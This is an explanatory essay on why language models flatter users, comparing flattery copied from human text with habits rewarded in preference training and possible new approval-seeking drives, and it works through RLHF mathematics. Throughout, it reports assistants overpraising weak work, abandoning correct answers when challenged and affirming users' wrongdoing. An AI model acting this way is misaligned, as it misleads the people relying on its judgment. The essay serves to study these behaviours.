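# Inherited Human Flattery and Newly Selected Drives in Language Models

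## What separates copied flattery from a drive that training creates?

Large language models first learn to predict human writing, and companies then train them further to act as assistants. These assistants tend to flatter people or agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. A model may flatter because the people whose writing it learned to predict flatter one another, because later training rewarded flattery, or both. The two origins lead to different expectations about how the model will behave in new situations.

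When a user shares a mediocre poem as their own work and an assistant calls it brilliant, the assistant may be flattering the user or may have misjudged the poem. To separate these possibilities, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants of the time to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, then asked again about the same text with a remark such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really like the poem" added. These remarks made the comments more positive, while users who said they disliked the text got harsher ones. Because the text was the same, its quality cannot explain the difference. Newer models also attribute depth to text that has little. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the sentence "The universe is the ground of a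 jumble of balance" as having "a poetic, contemplative quality."

If the model did not misjudge the poem, three explanations remain. The model may be continuing the conversation as a person would, because people who see a friend's poem usually say something kind. It may have praised poems during training, received good ratings for it and learned to praise more. Or training may have given it something that works like a wish for approval, and praise is the easiest way to get approval. All three would lead the model to call the poem "brilliant", so we need to know the model's history as well as its reply to tell them apart.

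### The stages of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of training stages that most modern models follow.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads the opening of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to raise the probability of the piece that actually followed. This rewards only accurate prediction, so predicting a cruel review counts as much as predicting a kind one. But Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting what people write takes some understanding of those people. In their example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and the model has to represent what each of them wants in order to continue the story sensibly. Pretraining produces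 a base model, which a developer can already turn into a crude assistant by giving it a transcript in which a helpful assistant answers questions and letting it continue.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also trains the model to predict text, but on a narrower set of data. The model learns to imitate the assistant's side of example conversations, including any flattery in it. Some of that flattery may come from earlier AI systems, which wrote some of the examples.

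Preference training favours answers that people like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices. The assistant then produces answers, the preference model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate preference model. Developers want good answers, but the data they can collect records which answers people preferred. In both methods, the rater's approval is therefore a proxy, something that went along with the intended goal in training but is not that goal.

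Some developers add outcome training, which is reinforcement learning with a checkable result, such as software that passes its tests or a correct sum. This training doesn't directly reward praise, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant.

Most earlier research blamed preference training for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues dispute this and place most of the origin earlier.

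### What counts as sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues apply the word "sycophancy" to cases where a model "seeks human approval in unwanted ways". That wording assumes a flattering model seeks something, which is the matter in dispute. It is safer to define the word by behaviour, as flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Sycophancy takes four main forms.

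The poem is a case of praise. Praise can be deserved, so Vennemeyer and colleagues measure only the surplus. They score how much praise a reply contains, *P*, and estimate how much the occasion warrants, *W*. The warranted amount rises with the gap between the quality of the user's contribution and what one would expect of that user: a five-year-old who solves a simple sum has earned a cheer, and an engineer has not. Excess praise is then

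max(0, *P* − *W*),

so a reply that praises too little simply scores zero. By this measure 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies were sycophantic, 15.1% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 32.3% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The averages hide a steep difference between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning and in 0.3% of those on chemistry, which suggests that a poem, with no answer key to check it against, is the sort of thing that draws flattery out. The line between warm and excessive is partly a matter of taste, though. Two schoolteachers with long experience agreed only moderately with the researchers' own labels (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

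Deference means moving towards a view that the user has stated. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27% when users suggested a wrong answer, even if they said they were really not sure. The assistants also went along with misattributed poems. When a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant discussed it as Plath's, although it could name Donne when asked who wrote it.

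Capitulation happens later in the conversation, when the user objects to the model's answer and the model abandons it. The objection can be as weak as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" After that challenge, Claude 1.3, a model from 2023, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Changing an answer is sometimes right, so Yang and colleagues count only changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

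The last form protects the user's self-image and does not depend on a stated opinion. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's term "face" for the self-image that people try to maintain in company. When one user asked whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park that had no bins, OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Across eight models, replies to requests for advice offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, against 22% for human advisers, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, against 60%. The gap rules out copying from those particular advisers, but the models could still have copied other people whose words appear in human writing, such as therapists, talk-show hosts and customer-service staff.

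These forms may have different causes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares agreement with praise, using only questions the model can demonstrably answer correctly, and concludes that sycophancy is not a single, functionally unified behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) adds that two models with equal sycophancy scores may fail for different reasons, one seeking approval and the other avoiding conflict, and may therefore behave differently in situations unlike those in their training. An explanation that is correct for the poem could therefore be wrong for capitulation.

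### Three origins and how to tell them apart

Each of the three explanations of the poem implies something about what would happen if part of the model's history or situation were different.

*Inherited flattery* is flattery that a model produces because it learned to predict people who flatter. It should appear after pretraining alone. To check, one can give the base model a conversation transcript containing the poem and read its continuations. If "brilliant" appears in them about as often as in the finished assistant's replies, later training isn't needed to explain the flattery.

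A *rewarded habit* is a behaviour that became more frequent because training rewarded that same behaviour. A developer can test for one by repeating post-training with everything the same except that praise is no longer rewarded. If overpraise drops back to the base model's level, the reward was sustaining it. The experiment is expensive, and only someone with the full training recipe can run it.

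A *newly selected drive* is an internal aim, such as winning approval, that training created and that the model can pursue in new ways. To look for one, a researcher can tell the trained model, without training it further, that this user marks down every compliment. A model with a drive for approval would then try to please the user in some other way, even one that had never been rewarded, perhaps by siding with the user's politics or not mentioning that the last stanza of the user's poem is weak.

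| | Appears after predicting human text alone? | Depends on reward for that same behaviour? | Finds new means to approval if the old ones fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited flattery | Yes | No | Only as far as the people it imitates would |
| Rewarded habit | No, or much less often | Yes | No |
| Newly selected drive | No | No, reward for approval by other means can be enough | Yes |

The top right-hand cell is hard to interpret. A courtier in a novel wants the king's favour and changes tactics when a compliment fails. A model that predicts courtiers well will also change tactics, and it will have learned to do so entirely from human text. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to attribute goals to the Assistant, the character whose lines the model produces, much as one attributes them to Linda and David. Flexible pursuit of approval is therefore not enough to show that training created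 the aim. One must also find that the base model lacked it. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has any agency beyond the character's, and a drive in the network could look the same from outside as one in the character.

A model's flattery can also be partly inherited and partly created by post-training. If a base model overpraises 30 out of 100 mediocre poems and the finished assistant overpraises 70, the simplest estimate is that 30 of those cases are inherited and post-training added the other 40.

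### Two meanings of "selected"

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. A pattern "is selected" by training when it gains influence, whether it already existed or is new.

The basic step of reinforcement learning resembles an orchestra audition, which selects good violinists but doesn't teach anyone to play. The model produces answers, and the update strengthens whatever lay behind the ones that scored well. An answer that the model never produces cannot be strengthened. *The behavioral selection model* uses this to explain why many current models probably finish training without some kinds of cheating that would have scored well, since they never tried them. A base model that already praises freely produces many flattering answers that training can reward, so its praise could increase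 a great deal without any new mechanism.

Training also teaches the model new things, however. Each update changes the network's weights, not a stock of ready-made replies. Many small changes could in principle add up to a computation that the base model did not have, such as one that estimates what the user would like to hear and steers the reply towards it. A graph of rising praise would look the same whether the model was using copied flattery more often or had learned this new computation.

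In a related debate in the philosophy of biology, Elliott Sober argued that natural selection cannot explain the traits of individual organisms. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, replies that this argument rests on a flawed counterfactual criterion for what is relevant to an explanation. The debate applies only partly to language models, because training changes a single network rather than breeding a population. But it suggests some care with the tests above. Even if a model would have flattered without reward, reward could still help explain how much it flatters now, and whom.

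The disputed comparison between training and evolution is about how new drives arise. Evolution favoured reproduction, and people acquired drives, such as a taste for sweetness, that were only correlated with it. A drive for approval created by training would be comparable to that taste, but an increase in copied compliments would not, because it requires no new drive.

### Why a habit is not yet an aim

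Reward can make a behaviour very frequent without giving it a purpose. William James explained how purposeful behaviour differs from mere attraction in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reprints. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card covering its poles, but Romeo will climb a wall that separates him from Juliet. "With the filings the path is fixed," James wrote, whereas the lover has a fixed end and can change his path to reach it.

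Experimental psychologists have a procedure for testing this. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, an action counts as goal-directed if it responds both to changes in the causal link between the action and its consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences. In the poem example, the researcher would first arrange for praise to stop winning approval, then for approval to stop mattering, for instance by telling the model that nobody will read the user's rating. If the praise were a habit, it would continue after both changes.

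*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) puts a similar idea in causal terms, defining an agent as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Its smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the odds are reversed and the mouse learns this, it will switch to going left if it is after the cheese, but will keep going right if it merely has a habit of doing so.

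This test can mislead when applied to trained models, as Kenton and colleagues show with a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat keeps switching as before, although a designer who knew about the change would have built a different one. The adaptation happens in the design process. They argue that the same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose behaviour is fixed once training ends. So if a developer retrains an assistant on raters who detest compliments, and the compliments stop, the training process has adapted, which is not evidence that the assistant itself has an aim. To test the assistant, a researcher has to keep its weights fixed while changing the consequences of flattery. This is at least feasible with a language model, because the researcher can describe the change in the conversation.

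Even then, the line between a habit and a drive is blurry. *The behavioral selection model* concedes that any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of something if the goal may be the action itself, so that a model "seeks" to output the word "brilliant". But models vary in how many different means they can use to reach the same end, and in how many situations. An assistant that is told to avoid "brilliant" and writes "dazzling" has barely adapted. One that notices a user's pride in being tough-minded, and writes a severe critique that spares everything the user cares about, is much closer to having a drive. An assistant that doesn't adapt may only have misunderstood what the researcher told it, so failure to adapt is weak evidence that the flattery is a habit.

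## How does predicting human text produce flattery?

Pretraining rewards a base model only for accurate prediction, not for pleasing anyone. But people often flatter one another, and in fairly predictable places, so a model that predicts human text well will produce flattery in those places too. To predict where flattery will appear, the model has to infer what sort of person is writing, and to whom.

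### How a model works out who is speaking

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model trained only to predict words comes to represent what the writer believes and wants, because this improves its predictions. In one example, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, an OpenAI model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as never having seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was wrong. So a model can write a judgment because the speaker would make it, even if the model would correct that judgment elsewhere.

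OpenAI had already trained that model beyond pretraining, so the example doesn't show that prediction is enough. Andreas's toy encyclopedia is a cleaner test. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements, each by a single author, and trained a small network to predict them without telling it who wrote what. By the middle of an article, a simple readout of the network's internal state could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for the first type, it wrote that type's statements 89% of the time. The encyclopedia contradicts itself, so the network had no consistent view of its own to express. It had learned several ways of writing and how to identify the one used in the current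 article.

Something similar happens with praise. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. It matched the direction of the star rating 92% of the time, although the network had never seen the ratings. Setting that unit to a high value made the network write favourable reviews, and setting it to a low value made it write hostile ones.

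In symbols, if *a* stands for a kind of speaker, a good prediction is a weighted average over the speakers who might be writing:

P(next words | text) = Σₐ P(*a* | text) × P(next words | *a*, text).

A language model doesn't have to carry out this sum explicitly, but a good one will behave roughly as if it did. Suppose that two kinds of people comment on poems, friends who praise a mediocre poem 90% of the time and critics who praise it 30% of the time. If either is equally likely to be replying, the predicted chance of praise is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. Now suppose the poet has also written, "I wrote this for my mother's birthday." People say that to friends more than to critics, so the chance that a friend is replying might rise to 80%, which would make the chance of praise 0.78. The remark can also raise the critics' 30%, since even a critic is gentler when writing to the poet. Sharma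 and colleagues saw this pattern in finished assistants, which were more positive about the same poem when the user claimed to have written it.

Predicting human text does not involve calculating whether the text will win approval. The people a model imitates may well have wanted something from their praise, but the model can reproduce that praise without having that motive. Labeling a speaker "Assistant" in a transcript also suggests someone whose job is to be helpful and agreeable, and a base model will continue the transcript accordingly.

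### How often people flatter, and why

People sometimes use flattery as a tactic. Psychologists use "ingratiation" for behaviour meant to make another person like you. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, describes two forms that resemble an assistant's deference and praise: insincere agreement with someone powerful, and compliments on points where that person wants approval but lacks confidence. A careful ingratiator disagrees about small things so that agreement on big ones looks sincere. Gordon pooled earlier research in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on ratings of someone's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much others liked them.

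People also flatter to spare each other's feelings. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built politeness theory on Goffman's idea of face, which they divided into two desires. As Cheng and colleagues explain, positive face is the desire for affirmation, and negative face is the desire for autonomy and freedom from imposition. Criticism threatens positive face and blunt instructions threaten negative face, so polite people soften both.

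For *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues asked 77 college students and 70 community members to record their social interactions and every lie they told for a week. The students told about two lies a day, or one in every three interactions, and the community members told about one a day, or one in every five. In both groups, about a quarter of the lies feigned a warmer feeling or opinion than the person had, as when someone "told her her muffins were the best ever." Multiplying these rates gives roughly one such lie in every 13 interactions for the students and one in every 21 for the community members. Only 3% of the students' lies and 1% of the community members' lies feigned a colder feeling or opinion.

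About a quarter of the lies were for someone else's benefit, and lies about feelings were especially likely to be of this kind. Self-serving lies were about twice as common, but they more often protected the liar's pride or comfort than won a practical advantage. Participants said they would tell more than 70% of their lies again. The diaries probably understate flattery, because they include only deliberate lies that people noticed and wrote down, and much praise is half sincere.

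A daily average also hides how people respond when someone shows them work she made or cares about. In *Truth and Investment*, DePaulo and Bell (1996) had 94 students choose the two paintings they liked most and the two they liked least from a set of 19, and write down their opinions. Each student then discussed the four paintings with an art student, who claimed a special attachment to one of the liked paintings and one of the disliked ones. She told half the participants that she had painted those two herself. Some participants were told to be honest, some to be polite, and the rest got no instructions. The artist did not get completely honest comments on the paintings she cared about in any of these conditions. Participants avoided giving a verdict, mentioned many good points and implied approval they did not feel, and some lied outright. Their comments still showed which of the two paintings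 they liked better. *Liking and Lying* (Bell and DePaulo, 1996), a related experiment with 48 women, found that participants told more kind lies to artists they liked.

This is close to the poem experiment, with people in place of assistants. A claim of authorship moved the comments in the same direction, so we would expect a model that only predicted people to shift too. But these were spoken conversations, and in DePaulo and colleagues' diaries, only about 1% of the interactions that contained a lie took place in writing. Language models learn from writing, so most of the flattery in their training data is second-hand, in fiction, interviews, published letters and forum threads. The psychologists' figures show that people flatter a good deal, but they don't measure how often flattery appears in training text.

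### The dispute over base models

If models inherit flattery, base models should show some of it. Perez and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave models a short biography of a user with known views, followed by a question on politics, philosophy or AI research, and counted how often the model chose the user's likely answer. On a two-option question, a model that ignored the user would choose that answer about half the time.

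Larger models agreed more, up to the largest, which had 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights). According to the summary of the result by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, RLHF did not reduce the agreement and sometimes increased it. Surprisingly, models without RLHF agreed about as much as those with it. Perez and colleagues thought this was worrying but perhaps to be expected, because the internet is full of conversations between people with similar views.

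Wei and colleagues then found the same trend in PaLM, a family of Google models. Agreement rose by 19.8% between the models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. When the researchers removed the user's opinion, the models no longer favoured the answers that matched it, so the opinion had caused the agreement. But larger models may agree more because they are better at working out which option fits the user's biography. A small model with an equal tendency to agree would often misjudge which option that was and appear independent. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT that teaches a model to follow written instructions, raised agreement in the smallest PaLM model by 26.0%, so pretraining was not the only source even in these experiments.

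*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's base models behaved differently. A researcher known as nostalgebraist put Perez and colleagues' questions to them, and in a fuller analysis in 2023 again found that they sided with the user only about half the time. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning, sided with the user about 93% of the time. The type of further training did not explain the difference, since two other OpenAI models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, had gone through the same type of fine-tuning but agreed 60% and 95% of the time. The human feedback data may have differed between them.

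Differences in scoring and prompt wording might have explained why the laboratories' base models disagreed. Perez and colleagues counted the questions on which the model gave the user's answer a higher probability, whereas nostalgebraist averaged the probabilities. If a model gives the user's answer a 60% chance on every question, the average is 60% but the count is 100%. However, nostalgebraist tried both methods on the OpenAI models and got very similar results. Changing the prompt by adding Anthropic's phrase "I believe the best answer is" also raised the result for OpenAI's davinci model only from 53.7% to 56.7%.

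The third was a suspicion that Anthropic's model with "0 steps of RLHF" was not really a base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had just read a set of example conversations, in this case fourteen with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. If the zero-step model had been trained this way, its agreement might have come from imitating that assistant rather than from raw internet text. When nostalgebraist asked, Ethan Perez replied that the study had used no context distillation, which leaves the suspicion, though reasonable, without support. Differences in the training text may account for the gap, but nobody in the exchange showed that they did.

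There was also a dispute about whether this agreement was flattery. A base model that agrees with the user may be predicting correctly, because liberal text tends to follow liberal text and conservative text tends to follow conservative text. The model would then be continuing a conversation in which people agree because they are like-minded, not to flatter each other. The strength of the effect startled nostalgebraist, who asked how a model could know that this particular assistant would agree so reliably. If six in ten such replies on the internet agree, a well-calibrated model should give agreement a probability of 60%, not 95%. Perez and colleagues' scoring method weakens this objection, since a slight preference for agreement on every question can produce a very high score. Like-mindedness is therefore a plausible explanation for the answers to these multiple-choice questions, which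 makes them weak evidence of inherited flattery.

A better test would attribute the opinions to a third person whom the assistant is not addressing. A model that predicts like-minded text should still drift towards those opinions, whereas one that predicts a flatterer should side with the person it is addressing. The result will probably vary with the prompt, because people agree on some websites and argue on others, and a base model's predictions depend on which kind of page the prompt resembles. It may also vary with the form of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports that sycophancy is typically well established by the end of pretraining and SFT, while *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which base models largely did not give up a correct answer when challenged without an argument. Newer base models have also learned from the output of earlier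 assistants, so their habits no longer come only from people.

### Why do assistants flatter more than people?

If finished assistants only copied people, they should flatter about as much as the people they copy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, extended their earlier comparison to eleven assistants, including GPT-5, and 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had also answered. The assistants protected the user's face far more often:

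| Behaviour in the reply | Assistants | People | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Hedges instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% | 63 |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% | 28 |

The gap averaged about 45 points across these requests and a set of Reddit posts whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. A separate study of eleven models, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts.

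The assistants therefore can't be copying the average online adviser, even allowing for how they choose words. Cheng and colleagues ran the open-weight models at a setting that makes likely words even more likely, which tends to exaggerate whatever the majority does. Most people accepted the user's framing, so the setting could explain part of the gap between models and people there. But only about a fifth of people's replies offered validation or hedged, so exaggerating the majority should have made both rarer.

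The assistants may still be copying people, but in a different role from Reddit commenters, such as friends or counsellors. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users are strangers to one another, so their advice may not resemble advice in close relationships. The students who discussed paintings face to face were much less frank than Reddit commenters. A test would compare an assistant's answers with those of counsellors or friends, and with those of its base model, on the same requests. *ELEPHANT* included only finished assistants, so its results cannot show whether pretraining or post-training produced the excess flattery.

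Part of the gap may be harmless warmth. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test of sycophancy, criticises *ELEPHANT* for counting warmth towards its score. *FIGS* had a model write replies that were as cold as possible by *ELEPHANT*'s three measures. These replies passed as free of sycophancy, but most failed a separate check on whether they gave the user an appropriate amount of validation. A kind reply to someone in distress can therefore raise the *ELEPHANT* score without misleading them.

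Another of Cheng and colleagues' tests is less exposed to this problem, because it measures the verdict. They took 1,591 Reddit posts about conflicts in which the forum had sided with the author, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. On average, the assistants told both parties that they were not at fault in 48% of the pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B. Cheng and colleagues point out that a person would take only one side, whatever their moral views, but a language model has learned from many people. When a couple argues, each spouse's friends tend to take that spouse's side, so a model that continues each story as a sympathetic friend would side with both. The toy encyclopedia showed the same pattern, since each article was consistent but the articles contradicted one another. Siding with both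 parties shows that the assistant has no stable verdict on the conflict, but it doesn't show that the assistant wants to please them.

Training a model on human text and then making it an assistant does not inevitably make it more accommodating than people. On posts where the forum had blamed the author, Gemini 1.5 Flash validated the author about as often as people did and accepted the author's framing 21 points less often.

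Rewards in post-training are an obvious possible cause of the rest. Cheng and colleagues found that, in the data developers use for preference training, the preferred answers contained more validation and more hedging than the rejected ones, but no more acceptance of the user's framing. The excess acceptance of framing is therefore harder to trace to a direct reward, and may come from the assistant's role. For example, one person asked how to become more fearless after a couple of bad falls and nearly being hit by a car while longboarding. A human adviser replied that fear was a friend and a good ally, whereas GPT-4o offered the strategies the person had asked for.

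## How does rewarding approved answers change a model's flattery?

In the data that Cheng and colleagues examined, the preferred answers contained more validation than the rejected ones, so preference training should make an assistant more validating. The size of the increase depends on how strongly raters favour validation, how far the developer lets the model change, and how often the model validated people before this training. A short formula connects these quantities.

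### From raters' choices to a changed model

In RLHF, developers train a preference model on raters' choices, then use its scores to train the assistant. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes using the same supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model to generate the answers that raters compare and as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

Developers commonly fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

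P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If two answers have equal scores, raters should choose each half the time. If one scores a unit higher, they should choose it 73% of the time.

Training for the score alone tends to go wrong, because the preference model is only an approximation of what people want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists some of the results, which include repeated text, sudden changes of language and readable mathematical reasoning with very wrong answers. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model, so that training aims for the highest value of

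average reward − *β* × KL(new model ‖ old model).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and large when the new model often gives answers that the old one rarely gave. The number *β* sets how heavily this difference is penalized, so a low *β* lets the model change a lot.

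This trade-off has an exact best solution:

P_new(*y* | *x*) = P_old(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / *β*) / *Z*(*x*).

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is a complete answer to it. P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the model gives that answer before and after this round of training, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the answer's score. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of P_old × exp(*r*/*β*) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

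*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the old model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence. The same formula covers outcome training, where a test supplies the reward, and underlies DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the formula can be rearranged to express an answer's reward in terms of its gain in probability, so the model can be fitted directly to the raters' choices. RLHF and DPO therefore have the same ideal solution, which actual training only approximates.

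### A worked example

Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its replies to mediocre poems, each flattering reply scores one unit more than each frank one, and *β* is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. This raises the odds from 0.25 to about 1.85, so the model now flatters in about 65% of its replies. Raters preferred flattery 73% of the time, which was enough to make it the model's usual response to these poems.

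The rate stops at 65% because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. Going from 20% to 65% adds 0.45 units of average reward and incurs a penalty of 0.24, for a net gain of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% would add 0.60 units but incur a penalty of 0.42, for a net gain of only 0.18.

With the same one-unit advantage, the result depends heavily on where the behaviour started:

| Rate before training | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 0.25 | *β* = 0.1 |
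|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 36% | 99.6% |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 7.4 in a million | 55 in a million | 2.2% |

For a one-in-a-million behaviour to reach 50%, its odds must rise about a million-fold. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the behaviour needs a reward advantage of 13.8*β*. Flattery that starts at 20% needs only 1.4*β*. If *β* is 0.5, the rare behaviour needs an advantage of 6.9 units, so raters would have to prefer it about 999 times in 1,000.

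Actual training is even less likely to strengthen rare behaviours than the formula suggests, because it can strengthen only answers that the model writes. A behaviour that occurs in one in a million answers has about a 10% chance of appearing at all in 100,000 answers.

So a single round of reward mostly strengthens what the model already does. Lambert describes a broader version of this idea, the elicitation theory of post-training, in which developers extract and amplify useful behaviours from the base model. But he expects the theory to remain correct only for lighter post-training, because developers are using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1, which made outcome training famous, used 147,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning, against 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model.

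### How repeated rounds can build something new

Developers often repeat the process, and each round can start from the model the last one produced. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that *k* such rounds have the same mathematical solution as one round with *β*/*k*. The one-in-a-million behaviour then needs an advantage of only 13.8*β*/*k* in each round.

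With a one-unit advantage and *β* at 0.5, the behaviour's rate after three rounds is only about 400 in a million, which a developer could easily miss. It reaches 2% after five rounds, 14% after six, and 55% after seven. These figures assume that the reward stays the same, but raters may start to mark down a strange behaviour if they see it spreading. Repeated rounds are also not fully equivalent to a lower *β*. In the experiments, the two matched on the preference model's score, but repeated rounds did better on the true reward that the preference model was meant to approximate.

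A behaviour that goes from very rare to common was still present at the start, but once it is common, the model can combine it with other behaviours more often. For example, a model might ask users what they are proudest of in one conversation in 1,000, and build its whole critique around sparing one part of the work equally rarely. If these behaviours are independent, it does both in one conversation in a million. If reward makes the question appear in half of all conversations, the combination appears in one in 2,000, and training can then reward the combination.

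Training can also create a new drive because the network uses the same weights for all its answers. A habit of calling poems brilliant is strengthened only by training on poems, but a computation that estimates what the user would like to hear could raise the score on poems, political questions and business plans, so updates from all of them would strengthen it. *The behavioral selection model* gives this as a reason to expect varied training to favour general motivations over collections of narrow ones. But it also notes that if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few narrow motivations may be enough to earn nearly all of it.

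Flattery can also spread without the model gaining a new aim. In the earlier example, friends and critics are equally common, and friends praise a mediocre poem 90% of the time and critics 30%. With a one-unit reward for praise and *β* at 0.5, the overall rate of praise rises from 60% to 92%, and the share of replies in the friend's manner rises from 50% to 70%. A model that now answers more like a friend may also side with the user in quarrels, although nobody rewarded that. So if rewarding praise makes a model more deferential, it may only be imitating a different sort of person.

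### When reward raises flattery and when it lowers it

The worked example assumed that every flattering reply outscored every frank one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the general case. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and set *A* to 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. For any such prompt, the best solution changes the rate of agreement by exactly

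Cov(*A*, exp(*r*/*β*)) / *Z*.

(Their paper uses *β* for the inverse of the *β* used here.) Cov is the covariance across the old model's answers. If agreeing answers have a larger average value of exp(*r*/*β*) than correcting ones, the covariance is positive and agreement rises. In the poem example, the covariance is 1.02 and *Z* is 2.28, which gives the increase of 45 percentage points. The covariance contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the old rate of agreement, so a model that almost never endorses a false belief changes very little unless the reward very strongly favors agreement.

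When training is weak, meaning that *β* is large, the condition simplifies, and agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. This mean-gap condition can fail when training is strong. Suppose that every correction scores 1, that 99 in 100 agreeing answers score 0, and that the remaining one, which is unusually charming, scores 5. The agreeing answers average only 0.05, and weak training with *β* at 5 lowers agreement from 20% to 17%. But with *β* at 0.5, training multiplies the weight of the charming answer by about 22,000 and agreement rises to 88%, so a developer who looked only at average scores would wrongly expect it to fall.

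The gap in average scores comes only from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in these comparisons. The proof assumes unlimited data and preferences that the scoring model can fit exactly. If the fit is imperfect, the raters' bias guarantees a gap only when it is larger than the error.

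Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons while the average score still favours correction. For example, if ten agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction, raters might choose nine of them 60% of the time and the tenth, which endorses something dangerous, 1% of the time. They would choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it would be about −0.09, so the average score would favour correction. A politically balanced set of prompts doesn't solve the problem of flattery, because raters may favour agreement with whichever view the user states.

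Some raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. Others may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that using separate raters would therefore produce less sycophantic models.

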